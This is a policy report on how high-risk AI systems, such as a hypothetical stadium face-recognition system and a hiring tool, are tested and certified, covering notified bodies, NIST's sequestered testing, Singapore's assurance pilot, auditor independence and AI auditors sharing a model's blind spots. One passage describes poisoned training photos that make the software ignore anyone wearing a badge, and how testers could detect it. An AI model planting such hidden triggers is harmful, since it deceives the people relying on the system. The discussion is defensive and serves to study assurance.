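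The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with an initial £100 million. The government says the institute focuses on the security risks of advanced AI, not on assurance across the whole AI industry. Congress allowed its US counterpart at NIST, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation since June 2025, up to $10 million for 2024. Both employ people who could help with the technical side of an assessment, but neither exists to approve hiring tools or stadium systems.

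National market surveillance authorities are more important for the hiring tool because they are the only public check on it. They also have to assess biometric systems intended for police use. An authority that cannot judge a bias test has to rely on the provider's account of it. Authorities therefore need many of the same skills as notified bodies, and they have to compete with private employers for people who have them.

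Member states must also set up at least one regulatory sandbox by August 2027, where companies can develop and test AI under an authority's supervision. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, draws on experience with similar schemes for financial technology, which took a lot of resources and directly helped only the few companies admitted. Taking part doesn't give an AI system a presumption of conformity, so if the stadium company went through a sandbox, it might submit a better application, but a notified body would still have to assess the system.

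### Do toolkits save expert labour?

Toolkits save some work, mainly programming. For illustration, if a company takes 10 days to write a robustness test and 3 to install a free one, a thousand companies would save 7,000 days in total, or the work of 35 people for a year. But the company's own experts, if it has any, still have to choose the data, measures and pass marks.

This is a problem because some companies hire outside assessors because they lack the skills in-house. A large software company with its own data scientists can make good use of AI Verify, but a small maker of hiring tools may run the standard tests without noticing that they don't fit its product. Even experts can run out of time, as Autischer and colleagues did with Fraunhofer's catalogue.

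An outside assessor saves time only if the company's results are good enough to use. If the notified body trusts the test data and can rerun the tests, it may need to run fewer of its own. Otherwise it has to ask for new tests, even if the report has an official name on it.

Governments could reduce the expert work needed by having a few specialists prepare test data and pass marks for a common use, such as ranking job applicants, so that a thousand companies don't each have to do it themselves. Getting the necessary data and equipment is a separate difficulty.

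### How much of the work can AI do?

AI could take over much of the document review and testing. Language models can compare a technical file with the Act's requirements, find contradictions between test reports, write test code and rerun a provider's calculations. Suppose this work takes 25 of the 40 days in each assessment, and AI cuts that to 5, including the time an assessor spends checking its output. Each assessment would then take 20 days, and 1,000 systems would need 100 assessors instead of 200.

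Assessors would spend the remaining 15 days on tasks such as visiting the company, interviewing staff and deciding whether an error rate is acceptable. AI could help with these too, for instance by suggesting interview questions. But the notified body remains responsible for its decision, and someone there has to understand the reasons well enough to defend them if the company appeals.

Accreditation bodies already expect certifiers to use AI. DAkkS and UKAS have jointly published guidance on what information certifiers should provide when they introduce AI. The guidance explains how existing requirements apply and adds no new ones, so a certifier can adopt AI without waiting for new accreditation rules. If its AI tool uses the same underlying model as the system it is assessing, the certifier still has to watch for weaknesses that the two share.

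Providers will also use AI to write longer technical files and update their products more often. If each system needs two assessments a year instead of one, the saving in the example disappears. The shortage could shift from people who can read a technical file to people who can tell when an AI has misread it. Junior assessors currently learn to do that by working through files themselves, so notified bodies that hand all of this work to AI may find it harder to train the experts they need.

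## What data, computing and access does testing need, and who can supply them?

Even an expert tester can find only the faults that the available access and data reveal. A tester with the least access enters inputs and looks at the outputs. This is enough to measure how often the stadium system confuses two faces, but it may not reveal why it does so.

| Access | What a tester can find in the stadium system | What stays hidden |
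|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Error rates, and differences between groups, for the faces tested | Causes of errors, and faults that only untried inputs trigger |
| Logs and documentation | A rise in alarms after an update, or a mismatch between the tested version and the one in use | Events the software did not record, such as banned visitors it missed |
| Training data | Wrong labels, groups with few photographs, people who also appear in the test data | What the model learned from the photographs |
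| Model internals | Parts of an image that drive a match, and weaknesses an attacker could exploit | How stewards and visitors behave, and much of the model's working that nobody can yet interpret |

Suppose someone has tampered with the training photographs so that the software ignores anyone wearing a certain badge. A tester who can only query the software would have to guess the badge, while a tester with the training data might notice hundreds of mislabelled photographs of people wearing it. But the training data alone would not reveal the software's error rate, so the tester needs both the data and the ability to query the software.

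Logs matter more for the hiring tool, because testing the model itself would not reveal how recruiters use its rankings. The logs could show, for example, that recruiters never open applications ranked below fiftieth, in which case the tool in effect rejects those applicants.

Data on ethnicity are especially hard to share. A provider may need them to check whether its system works worse for some groups, and Article 4a in the European Union's 2026 amendment allows this under strict conditions. One condition bars any other party from accessing the data, and the article has no exception for notified bodies or testing firms. Annex VII gives notified bodies access to test data, but it is unclear how the two rules fit together. The provider could run the assessor's calculations itself and hand over only the totals, though the assessor would then have to trust the provider's labels.

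The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias. A company that retrains its model every month, though, would want to keep the data for the next test.

### When the model comes from another company

If the hiring tool sends each application to a commercial language model over the internet, the tool's provider may only be able to send the model prompts and read its answers, like any other customer. In that case, an outside assessor could not get the model's training data or internals from the tool's provider.

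The amended Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model or component in it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The agreement must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", but the article sets no minimum level of access. A small maker of hiring tools will therefore have to negotiate over access with a supplier that can easily do without its business. The provider should ask for advance notice of new versions and for permission to run attack tests, which ordinary terms of use may forbid.

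Suppliers of free open-source tools are exempt from this duty, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are free. A company that downloads an open model can examine its parameters without help, but may still need to ask the supplier how it chose the training data.

Article 25(2) covers companies that turn someone else's system into a high-risk one, for example by selling a general chatbot as a hiring tool. The company becomes the provider. The original provider must cooperate with it and, where relevant, supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing.

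However, the original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough, and many companies will probably add it. The new provider would then be responsible for a system it cannot properly examine, so it should check the terms before building.

### Sequestered test data

Sequestered test data are data that the provider never sees. A public toolkit cannot contain them, because anyone who downloads the toolkit gets the data too. A developer could then train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting training material from the web without checking it.

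A public body can publish part of a dataset and withhold the rest. Kitware, a software company, describes a set of videos in which more than 100 actors performed scenes for multiple cameras. Developers can download the training and development part, and only NIST uses the evaluation part. A toolkit built around such a dataset would let companies practise on material similar to the real test.

Testers can also withhold only the correct answers. NIST's *ActEV 2019 Evaluation Plan* (2019), for a test of software that detects activities in video, offered two procedures. In the self-reported one, developers ran their software on their own computers and sent the output to NIST for scoring. In the independent one, they sent NIST the software, and NIST ran it on its own hardware using data withheld from developers. Self-reporting spares the public body most of the computing, but developers who hold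 the test videos could watch them and correct the output by hand.

Keeping test data secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check whether the labels are right or whether the photographs resemble those from a stadium gate. Developers who submit many versions can still learn something about the hidden data from their scores. In its 2024 test of face recognition in video, NIST limited each developer to one algorithm in the first round and two in the second, according to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024).

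### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which applies sequestered testing to a wider range of AI models. NIST's *AITE Overview* describes two ways to take part. Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs in its own closed environment. NIST's *FAQs* state that any model can enter if it works with the test's interface and meets the evaluation criteria. They also state that NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

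NIST publishes the results for every submitted system under the name of the organisation that entered it, so a company cannot keep a bad score private as it could when using a toolkit. The leaderboard will show each model's scores and their uncertainty, according to NIST's road map of 24 July (NIST, 2026).

| First tasks | What the model does | Trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dot control | Interprets images relating to tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
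| Human genome variants | Helps check possible genetic variants from images | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety events | Decides whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms |

The public safety test is the closest to the stadium system. According to the test specification from NIST (2026), the frames come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance, which human annotators watched and labelled. The model gets three frames and a fixed question, and answers yes or no.

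The scoring penalizes false alarms heavily. NIST gives a false alarm 20 times the weight of a miss and assumes only 1% of scenes contain an event. The score, where lower is better, is therefore the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate (20 × 0.99 / 0.01). A model that always answers "no" misses every event and scores 1. A model that finds every event but raises a false alarm in one uneventful scene out of a thousand scores 1.98, which is worse.

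These weights seem odd for emergencies, since missing a fire is usually worse than having a dispatcher look at three pictures. If a miss instead counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, the multiplier would be about 5, and the second model would score 0.005, which is excellent. A buyer who saw only the ranking could easily misjudge which model suited a control room.

AITE started with three tests and results from a single model. NIST plans to add very few tests and models in the first phase, but to offer hundreds of tests eventually. It warns that a model's performance on the current tasks may not carry over to new data, and that a result is not an endorsement.

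None of the first tasks would help the hiring tool's provider. But a group of employers could offer NIST a set of job applications to use as a hidden test, which the makers of hiring tools could not build themselves. The employers would have to agree on what counts as a good ranking. NIST selects early datasets by how easy they are to add and how useful they are likely to be.

### What face recognition tests can tell a stadium

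NIST has tested face recognition software for many years, and it has far more photographs than most private testers could assemble. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) describes using 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people to test one-to-many searches, in which software looks for a face in a database. Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs without seeing how it works (NIST, 2020). The one-to-many test was still running in August 2026, when the French biometrics company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in it.

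The stadium company could enter the same test and learn how its software compares with competitors'. But most of the photographs in the 2018 test were reasonably well-controlled portraits, so the results may not show how well the software works on gate-camera images of football fans who aren't posing.

NIST's video tests are more relevant. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best algorithms from 2015 and 2024 on the same videos. For one set, 11 consumer cameras filmed 50 actors in a sports arena, and the software searched a list of 480 people. The lowest miss rate fell from 24% in 2015 to 3% in 2024.

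That 3% applies at a threshold NIST set so that the software produced 200 false matches in 7,995 minutes of video, or about 1.5 per hour. At that rate, a club running 20 cameras for two hours before a match would get about 60 false alarms. A busy gate might produce many more, because more faces pass each camera. Nobody knew how many people appeared in the arena videos, so the club cannot convert the result into the figure it needs, false alarms per thousand visitors.

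Grother, Quinn and Ngan (2017), in *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects*, explain what else such a score leaves out. Visitors look at their phones, wear hats or stand behind taller people. The tests did not cover people who deliberately hide their faces, which can prevent recognition entirely. The algorithms were also research prototypes, so a customer might not have been able to buy the version that NIST tested.

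The club's staff also affect the result. Grother and colleagues say that people must review possible matches against a watchlist, that the number of alerts must suit the number of reviewers, and that reviewers make mistakes too. Reviewers can get bored when real matches are rare. Suppose the software recognises 97% of banned visitors and raises 40 false alarms per game, and stewards misjudge one alert in ten. The club would stop only about 87% of banned visitors (0.97 × 0.9) and turn away about four innocent people per game.

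Grother and colleagues call for field tests and measured adjustments at each site. Hom and colleagues cite Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain whose face recognition system, according to the Federal Trade Commission, produced thousands of false matches. A good laboratory score can help a club choose which product to try, but the club still has to test that product at its own gates.

### How much computing a face recognition test takes

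The 2024 video test ran on ordinary server processors, without the graphics chips that many AI systems use. Hom and colleagues report that NIST allowed each algorithm up to 1.5 seconds on a single processor core to process one person in one video frame, and one second to search a list of 10,000 people.

These limits allow a rough estimate of the computing needed. At an assumed ten frames per second with one face in each, the arena videos contain about 4.8 million faces to process. An algorithm that used all the permitted time would need about 2,000 core-hours, or 31 hours on a server with 64 cores. More faces per frame would increase the computing time, but a public laboratory could still run many such tests. The videos and their labels are much harder to obtain than the computers.

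Live use is more demanding because the software has to process faces as quickly as the camera records them. A camera that records ten frames a second with five faces in each would keep 75 cores busy at the same limit. Grother and colleagues found that only certain algorithms in the 2015 tests were fast enough for real-time use on a single server. The stadium company should therefore report accuracy and also speed on the club's own equipment.

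### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

Applications built on language models vary too much for one large collection of test data to cover them. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that paired 17 organisations deploying such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the firm testing it could not have built or deployed it.

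The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their findings cover how to test an application but not how many of the 17 worked well.

One application, at Changi General Hospital, summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the testing firm Softserve compared the final output with an expert's answers, then added two tests inside the application. The first compared the facts the model had extracted with the correct facts. The second worked out which recommendation those facts should lead to under the medical guideline. These tests could reveal a wrong polyp count even when the final recommendation was right. Both used ordinary code, which reduced the need for a language model as a judge.

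The other case closely resembles the hiring tool. Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up, makes software that screens and evaluates job candidates, and the testing firm Fairly AI checked it for bias. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes made-up candidate profiles that varied by sex, race and combinations of the two. Fairly AI measured bias with the impact ratio, usually one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool shortlists 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

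Made-up profiles avoid privacy problems. Two profiles that differ only in sex should get the same result, so testers can check for sex bias without knowing who would do the job better. But the test cannot show whether the tool ranks real applicants well. It might also miss a penalty for career breaks, which are more common among women, unless some profiles include such breaks. The pilot did not cover the part of Mind Interview's product that turns video or audio into text, so it would not have shown whether the software transcribed some accents less accurately than others.

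### What made the pilot's tests difficult

Finding or creating suitable test data was a problem in 13 of the 17 cases. The hospital had historical patient records, but someone had to relabel them before a computer could score the answers. Guardrails AI, the firm that tested Changi Airport's chatbot, invented types of passenger and used a language model to generate many questions they might ask.

Confidentiality, privacy or security constraints affected five cases, and slow or limited connections to the application were also common. In four cases, testers could not see enough of the steps inside the application to trace an error. Most testing firms used their own platforms, which they found hard to install inside a customer's network in the time available. They could work from outside the network if the application accepted external connections or the customer shared suitably protected data.

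Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work, spread over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. Participants did not report computing costs consistently, but the AI Verify Foundation found no sign that they were significant. This is partly because most tests used only a few hundred cases. Two testing firms used tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, and at that scale the cost of running language models could matter much more. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, Nicolas Miailhe of the testing firm PRISM Eval complains about the cost and complexity of testing for companies without large budgets or deep expertise.

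Human reviewers took part in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases (the Foundation's text and table disagree). Experts also chose the risks to test, labelled data and checked language models' judgements. Models have improved greatly since then and could take over more of the labelling. But the hospital still needs a doctor to decide which mistakes would endanger a patient. Experts with this kind of knowledge were hard to reach in four cases.

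### The sandbox that followed

Singapore made the pilot permanent in July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes a programme that matches companies with testing firms for up to three months and publishes a case study or report on each test. The programme does not provide a test environment or regulatory approval.

To enter the sandbox, an application must use a large language model or a model that handles several types of data, and the organisers must learn something new from testing it. The stadium system's specialised face-matching model would probably not qualify. A hiring tool might, but the organisers might turn away the tenth similar tool because they had already learned what they wanted to know. The sandbox is therefore useful for developing testing methods, but companies cannot count on it for routine tests.

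### Sandboxes and testing facilities in the EU

Member states must set up national regulatory sandboxes, and the 2026 amendment also lets the AI Office open an EU-wide one for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. A sandbox can include tests in real-world conditions, but Article 57 does not guarantee participants test data or computing.

Ahern expects companies to worry about confidentiality and points out that the authorities cannot relax the Act's rules for them. National sandboxes may also interpret the Act in different ways, so companies could choose the most convenient country. Advice from an authority is still valuable to a company that does not know which tests it needs, even if the company has to supply the data.

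Under the amended Article 60, a provider can also test a listed high-risk system in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, together with a future customer. This could suit the stadium company well, letting it test with a real club's cameras, lighting and stewards before selling the system. The people involved generally have to give informed consent, so the company would probably work with volunteers instead of scanning the whole crowd.

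The EU also co-funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI in manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities. Companies can test their products there in realistic conditions, which is especially useful for machines that are expensive or dangerous to test elsewhere. The four sectors do not include hiring, and testing at a facility does not replace a conformity assessment.

### The UK's Centre for AI Measurement

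The UK is paying for research into how to test AI. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, awards £10.5 million, excluding VAT, to the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national institute for measurement science. The laboratory is to run a new centre from April 2026 to March 2030, at about £2.6 million a year.

The centre is to develop evaluation methods, with a focus on highly capable AI, and help companies create assurance products. The National Physical Laboratory's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch* lists the opening event for 10 November 2026 and describes work on how to define what a test measures and quantify its uncertainty. Neither document promises a service where any company can submit its system for testing. However, the laboratory tests face recognition systems for police forces and reports how performance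 varies between demographic groups. The stadium company would benefit if the laboratory published those methods, even if the company could not use the laboratory's data.

### What to share and what to build for each system

Test software, hidden photo collections and the computers needed for testing are the cheapest resources to share, because a public body can pay for them once and use them to test many companies' systems. NIST's 2024 video evaluation tested 31 algorithms from 11 developers, partly on videos it had already used in 2015. If NIST had published those videos in full, developers could have trained their algorithms on them in the meantime, and the comparison would have been much less useful.

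Hiring tools have no comparable collection, but specialists could write several thousand fictional applications for nursing and warehouse work, publish some for practice and keep the rest hidden for a government test service. They would have to replace the hidden applications as jobs changed and developers learned from their scores.

Other resources have to come from the companies that build and use each system. The stadium company can learn from NIST whether its algorithm is competitive, but it needs a club's cooperation to run tests at the gates with volunteers, real cameras and stewards on duty. The hiring tool's provider has to negotiate access with its model supplier. It also has to obtain logs from employers, because only those logs can show what recruiters do with the rankings.

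## How independent are paid assessors and self-run tools?

The stadium company chooses and pays its own notified body. An assessor that refuses a certificate risks losing the client's later audits and renewals, and other companies may avoid an assessor known to be strict. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for relying on private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

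The same conflict arises in financial auditing, credit rating and pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

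Assessors also have reasons to be strict. They can lose their designation, and a scandal would make their certificates worth less to every client. The shortage of notified bodies may make it easier to be strict, because a body with an 18-month waiting list can replace a client that leaves. But the shortage could also make authorities reluctant to withdraw a designation.

### What the rules forbid

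The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 31* requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not take a direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any other activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The stadium company therefore can't pay the same notified body to repair its training data and then certify the result.

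Assessment is harder to separate from advice, because a notified body has to explain a refusal. The assessor is reporting a finding when it tells the stadium company that its test photographs include too few older women, but if it also tells the company how to retrain the model, it will later be checking its own advice.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from offering management system consultancy, and bars staff who have advised a client from auditing that client for two years. ISO/IEC 17065 bars product certifiers from designing the products they certify or advising their clients on them, and requires a mechanism for outside parties to help safeguard impartiality. Accreditation bodies check compliance by reading procedures and watching assessors at work, but don't normally repeat the assessors' tests.

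Article 31 lacks a rule found in the EU's 2008 template for product laws, under which the pay of an assessment body's top managers and assessors must not depend on the number of assessments carried out or their results. Article 31's general duty of impartiality probably rules out a bonus for each certificate, but an explicit ban would be easier to enforce. Neither the template's rule nor the impartiality duty stops an assessment body from depending on clients' fees.

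Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance, unless the state assumes liability or does the assessment itself. The risk of paying damages could make an assessor more careful, but only if people harmed by a certified system can win a claim against the assessor.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documentation. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had implanted PIP products in hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. PIP went bankrupt, and many of the women sought damages from PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland.

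TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit. It never ordered tests of the implants or examined PIP's business records, which could have shown what silicone the company was buying. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body that had evidence of a possible fault had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. Under the ruling, national law determines when a notified body must pay damages.

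National courts then reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017 but held in another PIP case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. French courts disagreed with one another for years, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

The PIP case shows that an assessor can miss a serious deception if the manufacturer knows when the assessor is coming and decides what it sees. It does not show that fees influenced TÜV Rheinland, which presented itself as another victim of the fraud. Unlike the EU's current medical device rules, Annex VII of the AI Act does not mention unannounced visits, so an AI assessor could announce every visit without clearly breaking a rule.

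### An experiment with pollution auditors

Better evidence on fees comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that has required highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

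But plants chose and paid their auditors, who competed fiercely on price. Duflo and colleagues estimate that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, while plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. So many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the results.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took the 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to have such audits, randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left 240 under the old one. They assigned an auditor at random to each plant in the new system and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy: the most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the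 next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| Result near the end of the second year | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment and central payment |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings of airborne particles in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over repeat checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

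Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% exceeded it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than the colleges found.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliant readings 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

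The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through cleaner wastewater. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. A likely reason is that the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The average also depends on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

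The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that this pay had its own effect, but its timing was not randomised.

### How far the result applies to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold in other sectors. But the stadium company has the same payment arrangement that they criticise, and its system would be fairly easy to check in the same way. A second laboratory could run the software on the same photographs and count the false alarms again. It would need the exact version that the assessor tested, which a company that updates its model every month may have replaced within weeks.

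Repeat checks would work less well for hiring tools. A second assessor could catch invented figures by recalculating how many women and men the tool shortlisted. Lenient judgements would be harder to detect, because two honest assessors might disagree about whether the difference was acceptable.

The size of the effect is also unlikely to carry over to AI. Gujarat's regulator, auditors and plants agreed beforehand that the old system produced unreliable data, so it had a lot of room for improvement. Notified bodies for AI will have to pass a more demanding approval process, and nobody can yet measure how often they wrongly approve systems, because they have barely started work. It would be wrong to assume that 29% of their favourable findings will be false, or that central payment would remove 80% of the false ones.

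Gujarat's regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. An honest report on the stadium system could also stop the company from selling it, because the notified body can refuse a certificate. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, a bad result has no such consequence.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

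Since July 2023, New York City law has required employers to publish annual bias audits of their hiring tools and to tell applicants that they use them. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices in the law's first months and found 18 reports and 13 notices. The 373 employers without a published report did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies. The law covers a tool's score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't tell whether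 either has classified itself correctly.

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a difference in selection rates deserves investigation. The pattern resembles the readings just under Gujarat's pollution limits, but the tools may really have met the guideline. Selective publication could also produce this pattern without any false reports. If 100 employers audited their tools and the 50 with ratios below 0.8 didn't publish them, the public would see 50 good results.

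The law gives employers a reason not to publish low ratios. It does not ban tools that have them, but publishing one could attract a discrimination lawsuit. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum penalty for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit could cost far more. Most employers also lease their tools, and neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data.

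The New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, later examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In an audit published in December 2025, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and its inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential breaches, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) by RiskTemplate, a compliance website.

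In a statement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller said that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

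An auditor's independence achieves little if the employer can decide whether to have an audit at all, as New York's law shows. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. The EU's hiring rules similarly let providers decide whether to claim an exemption, but those that do must register, so authorities at least have a list to check.

### Public toolkits and public conflicts of interest

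A provider that runs AI Verify on its own model is reviewing its own work, even if someone else wrote the software. Governments that publish toolkits also have their own interests. Singapore and the UK both want their AI industries to grow, and Google and Microsoft help lead the foundation that publishes AI Verify. An agency with these connections could favour tests that local companies or its partners pass easily. Open code offers some protection because outsiders can examine the tests and point out what is missing, but they can't see results that companies keep private.

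A government may also be the customer. When a biometric system is meant for police or immigration authorities, a market surveillance authority assesses it. The system's provider therefore can't choose the assessor, but one part of the state judges a product that another part wants. These systems are also registered in a non-public section of the EU database, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the authority's work.

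New York City has a similar problem with its own use of AI. The Comptroller criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city responded that its March 2026 report had documented a record number of tools, which is progress but doesn't show that the list is complete.

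Defenders of public testing can reply that public bodies answer to legislatures and do not depend on client fees. NIST can publish a company's poor face recognition score under the company's name without losing a customer. Public bodies are also audited, and the Comptroller's review shows that auditors can be blunt about a government's failures.

This is a good argument for having public bodies run tests, though accountability can be slow. The Comptroller's findings came out 29 months after the hiring law took effect. Legislatures also set public bodies' budgets and may cut them if the results embarrass an important industry. Public testers would be more independent if they had stable funding and were separate from the offices that promote or buy AI.

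### When the auditor uses the same AI

An assessor with no financial conflict can still repeat the provider's mistakes if both rely on the same AI model. Suppose the hiring tool uses GPT-4o to read CVs, and the provider tests it with Project Moonshot, which can use GPT-4o as a judge. If GPT-4o treats a career break as a sign of poor motivation when it reads a CV, it may make the same mistake when it judges the result and approve the tool's low score.

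Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading audits on this problem as well as on who controls the auditor. Their scales run from 0 to 3.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model version, instructions, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting |
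| 2 | A separate organisation that the provider hires and pays | At most a cloud service; the model family, supplier and tools all differ |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, that appoints and pays the auditor and can enforce access | No learned component; anyone can repeat the important checks |

A third scale covers whether someone could have altered the records. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a supplier won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared AI can't exceed 1. The provider of the hiring tool would therefore need to know which model its tester uses, but most certificates don't include that information.

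The scale for control is useful, but Ghanem and Al-Bander do not apply it consistently. They give notified bodies a 3, although the provider chooses and pays these bodies. By their own definition, the stadium company's assessor should get a 2.

Their argument about shared models rests on a formula from probability theory. Suppose the provider's checks and the auditor's checks each miss a fault with probability p, and the correlation between their misses is r. The probability that both miss it is:

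p² + r·p(1−p)

If the provider and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, the provider misses 100 out of 1,000. When their misses are unrelated (r = 0), the auditor catches 90 of those 100, so both miss 1% of all faults. At r = 0.5, the auditor catches 45 and both miss 5.5%. At r = 1, the auditor catches none.

When the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂, differ, p² becomes p₁p₂, and p(1−p) becomes √(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂)). At least one copy of the paper omits the square root, but the sentence after the formula is correct only if the root is included.

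Adding auditors helps less when they share the same weaknesses. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n auditors with correlation r provide as much information as n / (1 + (n−1)r) independent ones. At r = 0.5, a thousand auditors provide less information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges. However, those judges scored AI-generated answers, and auditors doing other work might share fewer blind spots.

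Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that an internal team using a second AI agent from the same model family would find and report only 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed, even when those faults leave a trace in the logs. They assume, without measuring, that 90% of the second agent's misses have causes it shares with the first, so it catches 9.9% of the remaining faults, and that the team reports 60% of what it catches (0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9%). Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out faults that human auditors find themselves.

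In the same model, an outside firm that uses the provider's model family finds and reports 8.9% of such faults, while an internal team using very different AI finds and reports 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that different technology can matter more than an outside auditor. But this ranking holds only if the internal team is fairly honest. If it reported only 10% of what it found, its figure would fall to about 8.6%, below the outside firm's. Gujarat's auditors show that it is unsafe to assume honest reporting when the audited company controls the auditor's pay.

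Having people or ordinary code repeat the most important checks is a sensible precaution. For example, a laboratory can film volunteers at the stadium gates and count the misses against a list of their names without an AI model to judge the result.

### Which remedies would help?

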